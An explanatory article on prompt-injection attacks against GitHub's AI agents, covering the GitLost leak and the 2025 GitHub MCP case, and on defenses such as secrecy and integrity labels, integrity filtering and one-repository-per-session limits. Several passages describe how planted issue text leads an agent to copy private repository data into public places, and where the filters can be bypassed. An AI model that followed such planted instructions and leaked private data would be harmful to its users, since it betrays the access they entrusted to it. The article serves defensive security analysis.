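GitHub's public response was slow. Noma had told GitHub before publishing its findings, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that Noma published with GitHub's knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't answered questions from the news site The Register or added the warning that Noma proposed for its documentation. Kiteworks's *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reported that GitHub had updated the documentation by July 23, though Noma maintained that the design flaw remained.

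### The GitHub MCP case of 2025

In May 2025, before GitLost, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs found a similar problem when they tested an assistant connected to GitHub's official MCP server. Willison describes the test in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. A user asked the assistant to look at the issues in a public repository. Text in one issue led it to gather information from the user's other repositories and propose a change to the public one, which exposed the names of private repositories.

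Checking the requester's permissions couldn't have helped, because the assistant had the user's own access, and the user was allowed to read every repository involved and write to the public one. GitLost used a workflow's token instead of the user's access, with much the same result.

Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". GitHub's MCP server supplied all three, and removing any one of them prevents the leak. Levi uses the same term in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* and traces the problem to a mismatch between where an agent's permissions are held and where its inputs come from.

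### Secrecy and integrity labels

Information-flow control is an older family of techniques that puts the missing rule into the system itself. It attaches labels to data and to the programs that handle it, and restricts where data may go after someone has read it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the version behind GitHub's agents. Every resource and every agent has two labels, each of which is a set of tags:

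- A secrecy label records where data came from, for instance a particular private repository.
- An integrity label records how far the system trusts the data.

Let S(r) and I(r) be the secrecy and integrity labels of a resource r. For an agent a, S(a) is the set of secrets it may handle and I(a) is the minimum integrity it accepts. The rules are

a may read r only if S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(r) ⊇ I(a)

a may write to r only if S(r) ⊇ S(a) and I(r) ⊆ I(a)

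In the payroll example, S(payroll) = {payroll} and S(web-app) = ∅, because anyone may read web-app. Looking only at secrecy, the rules give:

| Agent's secrecy label | Read payroll | Comment in web-app |
|---|---|---|
| {payroll} | allowed | refused |
| ∅ | refused | allowed |

Neither agent can put a salary in a public issue, whatever Cy writes there and however the model interprets it. The repository roles haven't changed. The labels only block combinations that the roles would have permitted.

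These rules are strict. An agent with the payroll tag can't comment in web-app even if it has never opened payroll, because its label reflects what it may read. If Ana wants to publish the company's total salary budget, someone with the authority to release it has to make an exception.

Integrity works in the opposite direction. Suppose web-app's main branch has the integrity label {reviewed} and Cy's issue has the empty label ∅. An agent that may write to main must have "reviewed" in its own label, so it can't read the issue. An agent with an empty label can read the issue but can write only to places that require no integrity, such as a draft branch. Ana then reviews the change before it moves from the draft branch to main, as the company's merge rule already requires.

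In GitHub's design, a component called a guard assigns the labels, and a separate monitor compares the sets. The guard for GitHub data must recognize merged commits and collaborators. The monitor treats tags as strings without interpreting them, so GitHub could add a source such as Jira, a project tracker, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor.

### Does GitHub enforce secrecy now?

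GitHub Next explained that in June 2026 the system tracked secrecy but didn't control it, and that filtering by integrity couldn't prevent leaks from one repository to another. GitLost was a leak of this kind.

That had changed by July 12. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request from that day, refers to two default protections in the gateway's specification. One overrides a workflow's list of readable repositories at run time and restricts it to public ones, apparently when the workflow itself runs in a public repository. The other takes into account whether a write's destination is public. It is unclear whether GitLost prompted the change, because the pull request only added a way to turn off protections that were already in the specification.

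A workflow's author can now switch off both protections or exempt particular tool servers from the destination check. GitHub's strict mode rejects the blanket opt-out but accepts a list of exempt servers.

Either protection should have stopped the GitLost comment, because code can keep a private file out of a public comment even if the model mistakes an issue's text for an instruction. According to The Next Web, Noma claims the flaw can't be fixed in code, but this is true only of the model, which may still make that mistake.

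The new protections cover flows from private to public. If the agent copied a salary from payroll into another private repository that Ben can read, a check based only on visibility would presumably allow it. Keeping colleagues' salaries from Ben requires a tag for each repository, as in the rules above.

### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub has gone further with integrity. Its filter turns an author's relationship to a repository into a level of trust, and removes items below a chosen level before the agent sees them. According to GitHub, the levels are, from highest to lowest:

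| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | items from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; pull requests on public repositories that don't come from a fork (an outside copy); trusted bots |
| unapproved | items from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | everything else, including items from people with no history in the repository |
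| blocked | items from accounts that the company has blocked |

A workflow's author sets a minimum called min-integrity. With a minimum of "approved", the agent sees approved and merged items. "Blocked" isn't available as a minimum, because the filter removes blocked items under every setting.

The company can also raise or lower individual items. The gateway works out an item's basic level from the table, then applies the first of these rules that fits:

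1. If the author is on the blocked list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", its level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, its level is at least approved.
4. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", its level is at least approved.
5. Otherwise it keeps its basic level.

These labels are ordinary GitHub issue tags, not the secrecy and integrity labels. A refusal overrides an approval, and a block overrides both. Another option lets maintainers change an item's level with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up from someone at the approved level or higher raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down lowers it to none. If an item has both, the thumbs-down overrides the thumbs-up, but neither can unblock an item from a blocked account.

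By default, the filter applies a minimum of "approved" in public repositories and no minimum in private and internal ones. GitHub logs each item it removes, along with its author and the reason, so a maintainer can start with a strict setting and relax it if the agent misses too much.

The filter can't give an agent access that its token lacks. It works alongside the permission records and mostly reuses them, so when Ben joins the company's GitHub organization, the agent can see his comments without anyone editing a rule about agents.

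### Cy's issue under three settings

Cy reports a bug in web-app. Whether the agent sees the report depends on the minimum level and on Cy's history:

| Minimum level | Cy has no history in web-app | Cy has had a change merged before | Ana adds an approval label |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved (the default) | removed | removed | visible |
| unapproved | removed | visible | visible |
| none | visible | visible | visible |

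With "approved", the agent can't read Cy's report until Ana has looked at it. This suits the bug-fixing workflow, because the agent writes code and Ana already decides which bugs it should fix. The company could also list "fix", the label that starts the run, as an approval label. Ana would then approve the text and start the agent with one click. But she may only glance at the report to decide that the bug is worth fixing, and she would need to read all of it to decide that the text is safe for an agent.

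Setting the minimum to "unapproved" lets the agent read content from people who have contributed before. Cy could qualify by fixing a typo. GitHub suggests this level for sorting community reports, but in web-app it would hide every newcomer's bug report from the agent, and newcomers are often the first to notice that the installation instructions don't work.

With "none", the agent reads everything except items from blocked accounts. GitHub recommends this for tasks such as spam detection, provided that nobody applies the agent's output without a review. A sorting agent could run this way safely if it had no access to payroll and could only suggest labels.

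GitHub also recommends "merged" for some agents that review or change code. The agent can't read even Ana's issues at that level, so this level suits routine cleanup of existing code better than fixing reported bugs.

These results apply to text that the agent fetches through GitHub's tools, because the gateway checks what those tools return. A workflow that copies the issue straight into the agent's instructions would presumably bypass the filter.

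The same caution applies to GitLost. Noma used its own repositories for the test, and an issue written from an owner's account would have counted as approved. So although MCP Directory lists integrity filtering among the defenses that were active, the test can't establish that the default setting lets a stranger's issue through.

### What an author's role doesn't reveal

Instead of judging the text, the filter checks a person's role, which describes their relationship to the organization. This is sensible because attackers can rephrase a hostile instruction endlessly, as GitHub Next points out, but rewording it won't make Cy a member of the company.

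The substitute fails when another account copies or summarizes the text. If Ana pastes Cy's report into an issue of her own, the new issue is approved because she wrote it. GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, so a summary of Cy's report that Copilot posts would also count as approved. The label depends on which account posted the text rather than who first wrote it, a weakness that provenance tracking is meant to avoid.

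Approval labels can similarly lead an agent to trust text it shouldn't. GitHub Next's example lists "triaged" as an approval label, and an agent that sorts issues is likely to apply a label with that name. If it does, an agent that reads strangers' text decides which text the next agent trusts. The company should let only people apply approval labels. Even then, someone with the triage role, which doesn't allow changes to code, may be able to approve text for an agent that can change code. Cy might also edit his issue after Ana has approved it, and the label would remain because it applies to the issue, not to one version of its text.

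Private repositories are a larger gap. Everything in them counts as approved, on the assumption that outsiders can't write there. But companies often copy outside text into private repositories, for example when a support system turns customers' emails into issues. A customer could write text that the agent treats like a message from Ana. A stricter minimum wouldn't help much, because only "merged" would exclude the email, and it would exclude Ana's issues too.

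The filter also doesn't detect stolen accounts. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over Ana's account, anything the attacker posts still counts as approved. The company can add the account to its blocked list, and GitHub lets a security team keep one such list for all workflows. A small gap remains even then, because the filter applies only the minimum level and the list of repositories to commands that a workflow runs before the agent starts. The blocked account's comments could still reach those commands.

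Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from information with the authority to permit something. The agent should be able to learn from Cy's report which button crashes the page, but the report should not affect whether the agent opens payroll. The filter can't enforce this distinction because it either hides the report or shows it whole. For agents that have to read text from strangers, protection has to come from limiting what they can reach and where they can write.

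### One repository per session

The simplest such limit is to let an agent use only one repository per session, which Arif Playbook's *Github MCP Attacks* lists among its remedies. After the GitHub MCP case, BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) similarly recommended giving an assistant access only to the repositories it needs.

A company can enforce this with GitHub's existing tokens. In the Hacker News discussion of the 2025 case, one commenter pointed out that GitHub offers tokens for a single repository, and that the attack would have failed with one. Another proposed limiting an agent to two parts of Willison's trifecta per session. Restricting each session to one repository usually achieves this. In a web-app session, the agent reads text from strangers and can publish, but has no private data. In a payroll session, it has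 private data but no public issues to read or answer.

The limit is cruder than the secrecy rule:

| Flow | One repository per session | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|
| payroll to web-app | blocked | blocked |
| web-app to payroll | blocked | allowed |
| payroll to another private repository | blocked | blocked, unless that repository's label includes payroll |
| Cy's issue to a branch of web-app | allowed | allowed |

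It blocks some harmless work, such as copying a public bug report into a private planning repository. But nobody has to label data, and the company doesn't depend on a guard to label it correctly.

The main drawback of limiting each session to one repository is that work spanning several becomes harder. When GitHub Agentic Workflows entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) quoted a customer at the car retailer Carvana who valued it for "changes that span multiple repositories". Renaming a function in a shared library, for example, means changing every project that calls it. With one repository per session, Ana would have to start a separate run in each project and tell each agent what the others had done. Carrying the information across the boundary herself would be slower, but someone who knows what is confidential would decide what to share.

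A company that can't accept this could let a session use several repositories only if they have the same readers. If the whole engineering team can read five private repositories, an agent working on those five can't show an engineer anything the engineer couldn't already open. According to GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations*, access beyond the workflow's own repository needs explicit authentication, and GitHub prefers its Apps to personal tokens for this. The company could create one App for each group of repositories with the same readers and give none of the Apps access to payroll.

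The repository limit covers only repositories. An agent with a web browser or a chat tool can publish a private file without touching a second repository, and the screenshots that Glow found had come from developers' screens. Saved notes can also bypass the limit if the agent carries them from a payroll session into a web-app session.

GitHub would still have refused Cy if he had tried to open the private repository himself, so Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, overstates the problem when he concludes from GitLost that "the private repo was never a security boundary". But that refusal protected the contents only as long as everyone with access kept them private. An agent that works in one repository at a time doesn't have to withhold content from other repositories, because it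 has none.
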